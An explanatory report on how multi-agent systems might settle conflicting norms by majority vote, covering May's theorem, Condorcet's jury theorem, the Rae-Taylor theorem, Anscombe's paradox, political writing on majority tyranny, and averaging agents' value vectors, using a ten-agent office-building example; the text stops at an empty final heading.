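# Resolving Conflicting Norms Among Agents by Majority Vote, and What Happens to Minority Values

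## What is a norm conflict, and why would agents settle it by vote?

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions, for itself or for a person or organisation it represents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect one another, such as trading programs on an exchange, robots in a warehouse or the controllers of a large building. Different people often build the agents for different purposes, so designers regulate such systems with norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit an action in given circumstances. Norms can conflict, and the agents then need a way to decide which one to follow. Majority voting is an obvious candidate because it is simple, needs few resources and treats every agent alike, but it has an obvious drawback for the agents that lose the vote.

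Suppose ten agents run the services of an office building, such as the cameras, door locks, lifts and heating. Six put safety first and four put privacy first. Safety and privacy are values, meaning things that an agent treats as worth promoting and uses to judge norms. (An agent "cares" about privacy only in the sense that its program ranks options higher when they protect more of it.) Because the agents share the equipment, they must choose one side of each of ten contested norms. On the first, six agents hold that the corridor cameras must record, and four hold that they must not. The other nine follow the same pattern, for instance whether the door locks must keep a log of names or must not.

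### How norms collide

Santos, Zahn and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017 in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* and found that researchers do not agree on everything a norm should contain. Three parts recur: an obligation, prohibition or permission; a behaviour; and an addressee, which may be an agent, a role or an organisation. Many formalisms add conditions that switch the norm on and off. One of the survey's examples obliges the intermediary in a share sale to agree to the terms of the contract upon signing, anywhere in the USA, during a single day.

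A norm conflict occurs when complying with one norm means violating another. Here, O means "obliged to" and F means "forbidden to". The conflict is direct when the same agent faces both Op and Fp, where p is some action. The camera controller would face a direct conflict if it took orders from all ten agents, with p standing for "record the corridor". An indirect conflict has the form Oq and Fp, where doing q involves doing p. For example, one norm might oblige the controller to give the fire service the last hour of footage on request, while another forbids it to record. A program that only compares the two norms misses this conflict, because one is about handing over footage and the other is about recording. The program also needs the fact that footage must be recorded before it can be handed over. In the systems that Santos and colleagues reviewed, the designer has to write such facts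 in by hand.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) adds a type of conflict in which two behaviours overlap but neither includes the other. For example, an obligation to film deliveries and a prohibition on filming visitors would conflict only when a visitor brings a parcel. Conflicts involving permissions are milder. If one norm permits an agent to record and another forbids it, the agent can avoid violating either by not recording.

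Much of this formal work is about one agent facing two conflicting norms. In the building, by contrast, each of the ten agents can have a consistent set of norms, and the conflict arises because one set of cameras has to serve all ten.

### Why the usual priority rules run out

Most of the established methods rank the two norms and apply the higher one. Three ranking principles come from law: *lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific norm, *lex posterior* to the more recent one, and *lex superior* to the one from the higher authority. Cholvy and Cuppens, whose work the survey covers, illustrate the first with table manners. One set of manners forbids eating with the fingers, and another permits it for asparagus. If the asparagus rule takes priority because it is more specific, the diner may use his fingers. But somebody has to give it that priority, and if the general rule were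 ranked higher, he would not be allowed to eat asparagus with his fingers.

None of the three principles does much to resolve the conflict over the corridor cameras. Both norms concern the same cameras in the same corridors at the same hours, so neither is an exception to the other. Specificity may also resolve fewer conflicts than it seems to. Olson and colleagues argue that some of the conflicts it supposedly resolves were never conflicts. For example, "you must cook on Monday" and "helping to cook is optional" are compatible, because there are other ways to cook on Monday.

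Recency fails for another reason. In a system that the survey describes, Şensoy and colleagues let the later norm win only if the same authority issued both. If the latest norm always won, a privacy-first agent in the building could restate its prohibition a minute after a safety-first agent stated its obligation, and the two could keep overriding each other indefinitely. Deferring to a higher authority doesn't work either, because the ten agents are equals and recognise none. If they all accepted the word of an owner, the owner could settle the conflict without a vote.

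The other main family of methods rewrites a norm to remove the overlap. If an agent is forbidden to deploy anything from 5 up to 10 units and obliged to deploy between 8 and 10, the prohibition can be shrunk to stop at 8. The building might similarly have its cameras record only at night. Such compromises are worth looking for, but the method needs a policy that determines which norm to shrink, and the agents disagree about that. Other methods have an agent compare its total motives for obeying the first norm and breaking the second with its total motives for doing the reverse. Ten agents split six to four will still be split six to four after each makes this comparison.

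The resolution techniques that Santos and colleagues catalogue do not include voting. The closest is a logic for merging databases by majority. If two sources list John as a student and a third does not, the merged database lists him as a student. However, this method combines information rather than norms. In the survey's closing pages, they also identify the ethical side of norm conflict as a gap in the literature.

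Engineers had used voting among agents for other purposes well before that. O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, mentions air-traffic control schemes from the early 1980s and critical systems in which three computers solve the same problem and the answer given by at least two of them prevails. It is easy to apply the same method to norms, but the three computers are all looking for the same correct answer, and it is far from clear that the six and the four are. Agents can also come to share a norm without voting, by imitating one another.

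### Majority voting and May's theorem

Norm-by-norm majority voting holds a separate yes-or-no vote on each norm. Let vᵢⱼ be agent i's vote on norm j, with +1 for one side and −1 for the other. For each norm j, add up the votes of all n agents:

Sⱼ = v₁ⱼ + v₂ⱼ + … + vₙⱼ

If Sⱼ is positive, the group adopts the first side as its norm; if it is negative, the group adopts the second; if it is zero, the vote is tied. For the cameras, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so they must record. The agents then move to the next norm with a new count. Each count follows the definition of majority rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

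Why this rule and not some other? An aggregation rule for a single norm is any function that turns the agents' votes into a group decision, and there are a great many of them. Ten agents who may not abstain can vote in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, and a rule may assign to each of these either side or a tie. That makes 3¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 489 digits. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that four conditions rule out all of them except one:

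- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. If two agents swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule favours neither side. If every agent reverses its vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: when an agent switches towards a side, the result never moves away from that side, and if there was a tie, the switch breaks it.

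(These are the modern names. May's own terms, in the lecture slides of Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, were decisive, egalitarian, neutral and positively responsive, and his version also lets a voter be indifferent.)

A short proof for ten agents shows that the rule must be majority rule. By anonymity, the result can depend only on how many agents vote to record. Reversing every vote in a five-five split gives another five-five split. Neutrality requires the result to flip, but anonymity requires it to stay the same, so it must be a tie. If one agent then switches to recording, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and recording wins six to four. Further switches in the same direction cannot undo this, so recording also wins with seven or more votes. By neutrality, it loses with four or fewer.

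The theorem also shows what each alternative to majority rule gives up. A rule that always follows one particular agent, or gives some agents heavier votes, violates anonymity. Keeping the cameras off unless seven of the ten agents want them on violates neutrality because it builds in a presumption for one side, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. Requiring seven votes for either side violates positive responsiveness because a move from five-five to six-four leaves the matter undecided.

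Of the four, anonymity is stronger than it looks. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, point out that many procedures violate it even though they give all voters identical roles. For example, nine agents might vote in three groups of three, with the majority of groups deciding the outcome. Every agent has the same role, but four votes can beat five if two fall in one group and two in another. A voting rule can therefore depart from majority rule without giving any agent a special role.

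One thing the theorem leaves out is how strongly the agents care. A vote is +1 or −1, so an agent that barely prefers recording counts as much as one for which recording defeats the point of its job. This does little harm when stakes are equal, because majority rule then leaves the fewest agents on the losing side, four instead of six in the case of the cameras. But suppose that getting its way is worth one unit to each safety-first agent and two units to each privacy-first agent. Recording then satisfies six units of preference and not recording satisfies eight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, showed that when stakes differ, the rule with the greatest total benefit is a weighted majority in which each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Under that rule the four would win. However, weighting votes violates anonymity,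 and it requires finding out what the stakes are when every agent has a reason to exaggerate.

The rule also omits history. Its only input is the current set of votes, so an agent that has lost nine times enters the tenth vote on the same terms as one that has won nine times. Compensating the losers of earlier votes would require a record of past results, which May's framework doesn't include. These omissions don't count against the theorem, which concerns a single choice between two options. A critic of norm-by-norm voting therefore has to argue either that one of the four conditions is wrong for some norm or that the agents should not decide each norm in isolation. The second argument seems to me more promising in general, since all four conditions look reasonable for any single vote.

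### Finding the right answer and settling a disagreement

People defend majority voting either because the procedure is fair or because its results are reliable, and these two reasons are easy to confuse. List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* connects the first to May's theorem and the second to Condorcet's jury theorem.

The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem, published in 1785, applies to questions that have a correct answer regardless of what the voters think, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether there is a fire on the third floor. If each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half and below 1, and the voters make their errors independently, then the majority in an odd-sized group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single voter. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

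If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) and the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With nine such agents, the figure rises to 90.1 percent, according to O'Leary's table. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If nine agents are each right 30 percent of the time, their majority is right only 9.9 percent of the time.

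In a building, the main assumption to worry about is that the agents' votes are independent. If six agents all read the same faulty smoke sensor, their votes amount to one observation, and counting them as six makes the group look much better informed than it is.

Where the assumptions do hold, though, a minority should treat losing the vote as evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the ten agents are each right 70 percent of the time, the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and the agents split six to four over whether there is a fire. The odds that the six are right are then (0.7/0.3)² to 1, a probability of about 84 percent, so the four should change their minds.

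With the camera norm, by contrast, all ten agents could agree on how many thefts the recordings would prevent and how many people they would expose, and still split six to four because they weigh safety and privacy differently. Unless one thinks that there is a correct weighting and that each agent is more likely than not to find it, there is no p to put into the formula, and the four learn from losing only that they are outnumbered. They can reasonably ask whether the procedure was fair to them.

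The two purposes also lead to different answers about who should vote. On questions of fact, it can be right to leave out the weaker judges. O'Leary cites calculations by Margolis in which the best agents are right 90 percent of the time. Adding a second group is then certain to help, whatever its size, only if its members are right more than 82 percent of the time. Nobody would exclude the privacy-first agents from the camera vote on such grounds, because their claim to a vote comes from having to live with the result.

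Real norms tend to mix predictions with value judgements. "The cameras must record" rests partly on a prediction about what recording will prevent and partly on a judgement about how much that is worth. Agents could vote on the prediction first, perhaps giving more weight to those that have predicted more accurately in the past, and then vote on the norm. If they hold only a single vote on the norm, it is hard to tell whether the losing side had the facts wrong or had different values.

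### Minorities on one vote and on many

In this report, a minority is the smaller side on a given question, whether or not its members are right. A cohesive minority holds the same position across many questions, as the four privacy-first agents do if they vote together on all ten norms. A persistent minority loses most or all of the votes in which it disagrees with the majority.

Voting together does not by itself make a minority persistent. If two safety-first agents vote for privacy on five of the ten norms, privacy wins those five by six votes to four, and the privacy-first agents win half of the decisions without changing their position.

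A series of six-four votes among ten agents doesn't necessarily produce a persistent minority. Ten such votes, one per norm, always produce forty individual defeats. If the losing side rotates evenly, every agent loses four votes and wins six, but if the same four agents lose each time, they each lose all ten and the other six lose none.

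## When does majority voting override the same minority again and again?

How agents' opinions correlate across norms determines whether the same agents keep losing. If an agent's allies on the cameras are no more likely than anyone else to be its allies on the door locks, defeats are spread across the group. If the same agents vote together on every norm, the smaller side loses every time.

### Independent votes and bloc votes

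Suppose nine agents (an odd number, to avoid ties) vote with no correlation at all, each tossing a fair coin on every norm. An agent is on the winning side when at least four of the other eight vote the same way as it does. Those eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. Exactly four agree with the agent in 70 of them, and more than four agree in 93. The agent therefore wins in 163 cases out of 256, or about 64 percent of the time.

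The figure is above one half because the agent's own vote decides the outcome whenever the other eight split evenly. This advantage shrinks as the group grows. Each agent wins 11/16 of the time (69 percent) in a group of five, but only 54 percent of the time in a group of 101. Long losing streaks are still rare, even in a large group. With nine agents, the chance that a given agent loses ten votes in a row is (93/256)¹⁰, about 1 in 25,000.

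In the building, the same four agents lose every vote, but a designer who monitored only the average would miss this, because the average agent still wins 60 percent of the time, almost as often as the coin-tossers.

How often the four lose depends on the majority's cohesion as well as their own. Suppose the four always vote for privacy, but each of the six safety-first agents also votes for privacy on any given norm with some small probability, independently of the others. One defector produces a tie, which a coin toss settles, and two or more give privacy the win. If each safety-first agent defects one time in ten, the four win 29 percent of the norms. If each defects one time in five, the four win 54 percent, even though they are still outnumbered. Six copies of the same deterministic program would always vote together if given the same inputs, unlike human legislators, who sometimes defect.

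### The Rae-Taylor theorem

The best case for majority rule over a long series of votes comes from political science. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a committee must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. A committee of n members has n possible rules, from "any one member is enough" to "everyone must agree". Rae judged each rule by how often the committee would reject a motion that a member supports or adopt one that the member opposes. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority rule minimizes the combined probability of these two outcomes.

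If nine agents each vote by tossing a coin, each has a 36.3 percent chance of being on the losing side when a motion needs five votes to pass. The chance rises to 39.1 percent when a motion needs six votes, 44.5 percent when it needs seven, and 49.8 percent when it needs all nine or only one. A stricter rule than majority sometimes lets a few opponents block a motion that most agents want, and a laxer rule sometimes lets a few supporters pass one that most agents reject. Majority rule never leaves more than half the agents on the losing side, so it produces the fewest losers on every vote. If the agents are interchangeable, it therefore also gives each of them the lowest risk of losing.

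The theorem assumes that members vote independently, that each is as likely to be for a motion as against it, and that nobody knows in advance which side they will be on. It also treats all defeats as equally bad. Rae noticed that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. In that case majority rule can lose its advantage. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) reports that any higher threshold may be best, depending on how much worse one kind of defeat is than the other.

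Cohesive blocs violate the theorem's independence assumption, but Schmitz and Tröger point out that the argument carries over to correlated opinions as long as every agent always has the same amount at stake. In the building, for example, if the four minority agents got their way on four of the ten norms, the number of individual defeats would rise from forty to forty-eight, because each of those four norms would go against six agents instead of four. An agent that had to choose a voting rule before learning its own values, with a six in ten chance of turning out safety-first, would expect to win 60 percent of its votes under majority rule and 52 percent under the alternative.

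With fixed blocs, the 60 percent average win rate describes no individual agent, because agents in the majority always win and agents in the minority never do. The average gives a privacy-first agent that knows its own values no reason to favor majority rule. Even an agent that doesn't yet know its values might accept an average win rate eight percentage points lower to avoid a 40 percent chance of losing every vote. So the theorem supports majority rule only for agents that don't know which side they will be on and care only about their expected number of wins, which is much narrower support than it is usually thought to provide.

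Rae also gives a reason to think independent voting may not last. In a committee of five, three members can agree to vote privately first and then all back the choice of their own majority. Each of the three then wins 12/16 of the time instead of 11/16, even though their opinions are unrelated. The two outsiders drop from 11/16 to 8/16, because the pact settles every vote without them. In a group of nine, a pact of five would raise its members from 64 to 69 percent and lower the other four to 50 percent. Majority rule therefore rewards agents for forming a bloc, at the expense of those left out.

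### When the losers have more at stake

The assumption of equal stakes is the other weak point. In the earlier example, each safety-first agent had 1 unit at stake and each privacy-first agent had 2. Every norm that passes by six to four therefore gives the majority 6 units and takes 8 from the minority, leaving the group 2 units worse off. This is the problem of intensity, which Rae deliberately set aside as intractable.

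Whether agents have a reason to change the voting rule depends on who loses. If the losing side rotates evenly over ten such norms, each agent gains 1 unit six times and loses 2 units four times, ending up 2 units worse off than if the group had adopted no norms. All ten agents then have a reason to change the rule. If the same four agents lose every time, the group's total loss is still 20 units, but each of the four loses 20 units while each of the other six gains 10. The six have enough votes to change the rule, but they no longer have a reason to do so.

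Weighting votes by reported stakes would reward exaggeration, because if claiming to care strongly ever improved an agent's chances, every agent on that side would make the claim. Schmitz and Tröger consider rules that treat all agents alike, involve no payments, and make honest reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report. They show that under any such rule, the result can depend only on how many agents are on each side.

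Without measuring intensity, a designer can still use what Schmitz and Tröger call a "weak majority rule", which adopts the larger side's position only if that side reaches a set size and otherwise decides at random. If the building required seven votes, a coin toss would decide each six-four norm, and the expected loss would fall from 2 units to 1. But the coin toss helps only where small sides tend to have much more at stake. With equal stakes, recording would be worth 6 − 4 = 2 units to the group, and the coin toss would cut the expected gain to 1.

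In human elections, the effort of voting can help a minority that has more at stake. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, majority rule in large elections picks the option with the greatest total benefit, because the side with more at stake turns out at a higher rate. But ten agents are not a large electorate, and voting takes a program almost no effort, so turnout would not depend on the stakes.

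### Anscombe's paradox

The losers in these examples have always been a minority. It is also possible for most of the agents to lose on most of the norms, even though a majority decides every one of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this in 1976. The smallest version in Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, has five voters and three issues, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here the voters are agents deciding on three building norms:

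| Agent | Cameras record | Locks log names | Lifts count passengers | Norms won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Each norm passes by three to two, but A, B and C each get their way on one norm and lose on the other two. If the group voted on the three norms as a package, A, B and C would outvote the other two members and reject it. The group would also prefer the opposite package, 000, by three to two, even though 000 goes against the majority on every norm.

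The agents in this table win nine of their fifteen votes, or 60 percent, the same share as in the ten-agent building. But here the losses fall on A, B and C, who are not a cohesive minority, since any two of them disagree on two of the three norms. A minority can also win persistently. D and E are outnumbered, but they vote as a pair, and a different third agent joins them each time.

Under Carl Wagner's rule of three-fourths, published in 1983, the paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the voters across the issues. In that case, at least 75 percent of all individual votes match the result. If the paradox did occur, more than half the voters would disagree with the result on more than half the issues. Those voters would match the result less than 50 percent of the time, and the rest could match it at most 100 percent of the time. Because the first group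 is larger, the overall share of matching votes would be below 75 percent, which is a contradiction.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary to prevent the paradox. The building's majorities average only 60 percent, yet it has no paradox because the six who win are themselves a majority. The bigger problem is that the rule doesn't protect a persistent minority. If eight agents outvoted the same two on all ten norms, the average majority would be 80 percent, and the two would lose every vote. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also report a result from Laffond and Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41 percent, of the issues. This condition does limit how persistent a minority can be, but only by assuming that nobody disagrees very much.

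Where the paradox occurs, a compromise can restore majority support. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that with t issues, you can always reach a package with at least as many supporters as opponents by changing at most (t − 1)/2 of the majority's decisions, rounded down. A supporter is a voter who agrees with more than half of the package. For ten norms, that means at most four changes. A computer can find such a package efficiently, but deciding in general whether fewer changes would be enough is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

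For the five agents, dropping passenger counts is enough to win majority support. The resulting package, 110, keeps recording and logging and wins by four to one. Overall satisfaction falls only slightly, from nine matches with the fifteen individual votes to eight. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that with three issues the best such compromise always keeps at least five sixths of the matches. But C, which voted 001, had won one norm of three and now wins none. The same happens to A or B if the group drops the first or second norm instead, so in this case satisfying the frustrated majority leaves one agent losing on every norm. In the ten-agent building the compromise result changes nothing, because the all-safety package already has six supporters.

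These results treat all issues as equally important. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) allows issues to have different weights. If all voters agree on the weights, the results change very little. Some package with at least as many supporters as opponents always follows the majority on issues that carry more than half of the total weight. The three-fourths rule also holds, provided that the average majority is weighted.

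If the voters weigh the issues differently, the guarantee for compromises no longer holds. In a construction from the paper, with numbers filled in, there are eleven agents and two norms. Everyone agrees on the second norm. On the first, five agents want the cameras to record and place 96 percent of their weight on that question, while six are opposed and place two thirds of theirs on it. Recording wins by 4.8 to 4 when votes are weighted, but any package that includes it loses the head count by six to five, because it goes against the six on most of what matters to them. A package can therefore have majority support only if it goes against the weighted majority on the first norm, which carries 80 percent of the group's total weight. Other numbers can make the gap arbitrarily large, so bundling the norms doesn't remove the intensity problem.

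### The tyranny of the majority

Political writers worried about persistent majorities long before anyone proved theorems about them. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the common good. A majority faction is more dangerous because it wins the votes, whereas a minority faction can be voted down. When a law concerns private debts, for example, creditors and debtors judge their own case, and the larger group can be expected to win.

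Madison thought that moral and religious motives would not restrain such a majority. His remedy was a large republic. In a small society with few interests, a majority will often share the same one. A large republic has more interests, so a majority is less likely to have a common motive for oppression, and people who do share one will find it harder to find each other and act together. In the terms used here, he wanted to reduce the correlation between votes.

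Madison's remedy of enlarging the group only partly works for agents. It helps if the newcomers have different values, but a hundred agents made up of sixty copies of the safety-first program and forty copies of the privacy-first one would vote just as the ten do. Madison also relied on the difficulty of coordinating as a second safeguard, but programs that can exchange messages instantly have little difficulty coordinating.

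Alexis de Tocqueville objected to giving a majority unlimited power. In a passage of *Democracy in America* that Democracy Web's *Majority Rule, Minority Rights* reproduces, he argued that a majority with absolute power may wrong its adversaries, just as one man may. He would refuse such power to any one of his equals, so he would not grant it to any number of them. His objection applies even to a majority that wins only once, if nothing limits what it may decide. Losing repeatedly is worse for a minority, since one that expects to win later can at least hope to undo the damage.

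John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that electing legislators by majority vote in separate districts weakens minorities of opinion and can even thwart the popular will (Eisenberg, *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*). If bare majorities decide every district and a bare majority of legislators then passes a law, the legislators who passed it may have been elected by little more than a quarter of all voters. Two layers of majority voting can therefore defeat both the minority in a district and the majority of all voters.

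The legal scholar Lani Guinier, who wrote *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), came closest to addressing repeated defeat. Her *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power* explains that people regard winner-takes-all voting as fair because they expect majorities to change. Today's winners may need allies or be outvoted tomorrow, so they have a reason to treat today's losers well. A permanent majority has no such reason. Guinier wanted electoral rules that would curb the excesses of majority rule, and Eisenberg's review stresses that she did not want to abolish it. The six safety-first agents fit her description of a permanent majority, and nothing in the voting procedure gives them a reason to consider what the other four would accept.

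The standard reply is that somebody has to decide, and a rule that stops a majority from getting its way lets a minority get its way instead. It is hard to see why the smaller group has the better claim. Rae quotes Abraham Lincoln, who held that unanimity was impossible and permanent minority rule inadmissible, so rejecting the majority principle left only anarchy or despotism. Rae himself concluded that a faction can exploit others under other decision rules too. If switching the cameras off took seven votes, four safety-first agents could keep them running against the wishes of the other six.

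McGann argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Once the cameras are recording, the four who object to them need two converts to stop them under majority rule, and three if a change takes seven votes. A higher threshold would help the four only if the cameras were off when the rule came in. This is a serious argument against assuming that minorities always gain when decisions are harder to make.

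Still, it works only if the four can win over two of the six. Among people, minorities often gain such support by trading their votes on one matter for votes on another. In the building the four have nothing to trade, because the six agree on all ten norms and already win every vote. But suppose the six split three against three on an eleventh norm, about who pays for repairs, and the four don't care how it is settled. Three safety-first agents on the same side of that split, if they care more about repairs than about cameras, could then vote against recording in return for the four votes they need to win on repairs. A minority's prospects under majority rule thus depend heavily on whether members of the majority disagree about anything.

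The reply also has more force for one norm than for ten. On the cameras alone, either six agents lose or four do, and it is reasonable to prefer the smaller number. Over ten norms, neither group has to win every time. The four could decide some norms and the six the rest, though each norm the four decide adds two individual defeats. Political protections also differ in how they override the majority. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the United States Bill of Rights, which protects the rights of individuals, from the Senate filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. Lincoln's objection is much stronger against the filibuster than against the Bill of Rights.

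## Does averaging agents' values treat minorities better than counting votes?

A vote on a norm records which side an agent takes, but not how much each of its values counted in the choice. Agents with explicit values could instead average those values and then find the norms that best serve the average. A minority's values would then carry some weight in every decision, even those it would lose in a vote. Averaging does treat minorities better than counting votes, but only if agents report their values honestly, and mainly on norms where the minority gains much more than the majority loses.

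### From values to norms in two steps

Research on choosing norms by their values began with a single decision-maker. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) describes a regulator choosing among candidate norms that cannot all apply at once. Some norms exclude each other, some are interchangeable, and some are more general versions of others. The regulator writes these relations as constraints in a linear program, a type of optimisation problem, and a solver finds the best permissible set of norms.

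Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, developed a version that needs no numerical scores. The regulator only ranks the values and states which norms promote which value. Norms that promote the top value rank first, and the best set is the one with the most norms from the top rank, with lower ranks breaking ties. In their example, an airport can either let everyone cross the border freely, which promotes free movement, or adopt some or all of six norms that promote safety, such as a passport check or a customs form. A regulator that ranks free movement above safety therefore gets the one free-crossing norm and none of the six safety norms.

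A norm that serves a lower-ranked value is still selected if it does not conflict with a norm that serves a higher-ranked one. In a smaller example from the same paper, the first norm serves the top value, the second and third serve the other value, and the first excludes the second. The method selects the first and the third.

In the building, however, each of the ten privacy norms conflicts with a safety norm, and only one norm in each pair can be adopted. Once safety ranks above privacy, the safety norm wins in all ten pairs. If the agents settle that ranking by majority vote, the privacy-first agents lose ten norms in a single ballot. They are arguably worse off than if the agents voted on each norm separately, because they could then win an occasional norm when two agents from the majority voted with them.

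Serramia and colleagues take the value ranking as given, so ten agents with different value systems must first combine them into one, then select the norms that best serve it. The second step uses only the combined system. Suppose one group contains four privacy-first agents and another contains none, but the first step gives both groups the same value system, with no weight on privacy. The second step must then choose the same norms for both. A value that gets no weight in the first step therefore cannot influence which norms are chosen, however many of them bear on it.

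### Averaging preference vectors

The simplest way to combine value systems is to average them. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that does this using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should hit when an accident is unavoidable. Their data contained about 18 million choices from 1.3 million people.

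Their system first collects each person's choices between pairs of outcomes, which are described by features such as the number and age of the victims. From those choices it learns a preference vector for each person, with one weight per feature. An outcome's score for that person is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. The system then averages the vectors into one model of the population. When a car faces a real dilemma, the system uses this model to estimate how the population would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to the estimated rankings.

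Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the models they use, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any anonymous and neutral voting rule that never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. A minority that loses out when values are averaged therefore cannot recover through a better rule at the voting stage.

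One argument for averaging, from a paper by Conitzer and others, is that it cancels out individual moral mistakes. That is a good reason to average if people's differences are errors scattered around a correct answer, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but a weak one if four agents consistently give privacy more weight than the other six do.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how much a cohesive minority gets from the average when there are two groups and all members of a group share the same vector. The minority is a share a of the population, and every vector has length 1. The angle f between the two groups' vectors measures their disagreement. If the options vary equally in all directions, the groups disagree on none of the comparisons at 0 degrees, half at 90 and all at 180.

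The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors. Its angle from the majority's vector, g, satisfies

tan g = a sin f / (1 − a + a cos f)

The average overrules the majority only on comparisons that fall within the angle g, while the groups dispute everything within the angle f. The minority therefore wins a fraction g/f of the disputes. For minorities of 40 and 20 percent, the formula gives:

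| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0° | Almost none | 40% | 20% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 2% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under majority voting, the minority would win nothing in any row. With averaging, it wins something in every row except the last, but always less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the disagreement does. Averaging therefore gives the most to a minority that rarely disagrees with the majority and least needs protection.

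The building example shows why. Suppose the six score options only on safety and the four only on privacy, so their vectors are 90 degrees apart. The average gives safety a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4, so the privacy side of a norm wins whenever it gains more than 1.5 times as much privacy as it loses in safety. Leaving names out of the lift records might meet that threshold, because it reduces safety only slightly. If a norm trades the two values evenly, the majority's side wins. At 180 degrees every norm is an even trade, since whatever raises one group's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so averaging gives the same results as counting votes.

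Feffer and colleagues treat each group as uniform only to keep the analysis clear, and they argue that the problem persists when opinions vary within a group. The assumption that options vary equally in all directions seems to matter more for norms. A group that has already settled its easy questions will mostly have close trade-offs left, and the minority would win those less often than the table suggests.

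### What happens when agents misreport their values

These figures also assume that agents report their values honestly. An agent can often bring the average closer to its own vector by reporting a different one, just as a buyer who expects to split the difference opens with a low offer. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game in which each group chooses a vector to report. They look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, which is a pair of reports, chosen without randomising, where neither group could do better by changing only its own.

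The majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, because it can cancel whatever the minority reports. Suppose that the majority's true vector points north and that the minority, with 40 percent of the population, reports a vector pointing due east. The minority's report pulls the average east by 0.4. If the majority reports a vector 41.8 degrees west of north, it pulls the average west by 0.6 × sin 41.8°, which is also 0.4, so the average points north, as the majority wants. The majority can always find a report that achieves this, so it would abandon any report that did not, and no other outcome can be an equilibrium. When the two groups' true vectors are 90 degrees apart, the share of disputes the minority wins falls from 37 percent under honest reporting to zero.

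Sometimes the reports never settle, because an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(a/(1 − a)), where a is the minority's share. For a minority of 40 percent, the limit is about 138 degrees. Suppose the majority's true vector points north and the minority's points 150 degrees east of north. Once the majority has leaned west to cancel the minority's eastward pull, the minority can switch to pulling west and move the average to about 84 degrees west of north. The average is then 126 degrees from the minority's true vector, measured through the south, instead of 150. The majority then has to lean east, the minority switches back, and the cycle repeats. For a minority of 20 percent the limit is about 166 degrees, so the instability mainly affects groups of similar size with nearly opposite values.

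Feffer and colleagues argue informally that agents acting alone would produce the same result as a coordinated group, provided that they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no such information, and they compared pairs of outcomes instead of submitting vectors. A program could calculate its best report almost instantly. Whether it can submit a false one depends on who built the agents. An owner who wrote all ten can read their weights directly, but ten tenants who each supply their own agent will probably have to trust each other's reports.

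Other ways of combining vectors avoid some of these problems. Taking the median of each weight gives no single agent a reason to lie, but with two uniform groups the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one agent chosen at random would also remove the incentive to lie and would give the minority its proportional share on average, but each outcome would depend on chance.

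### Median, mean or midpoint

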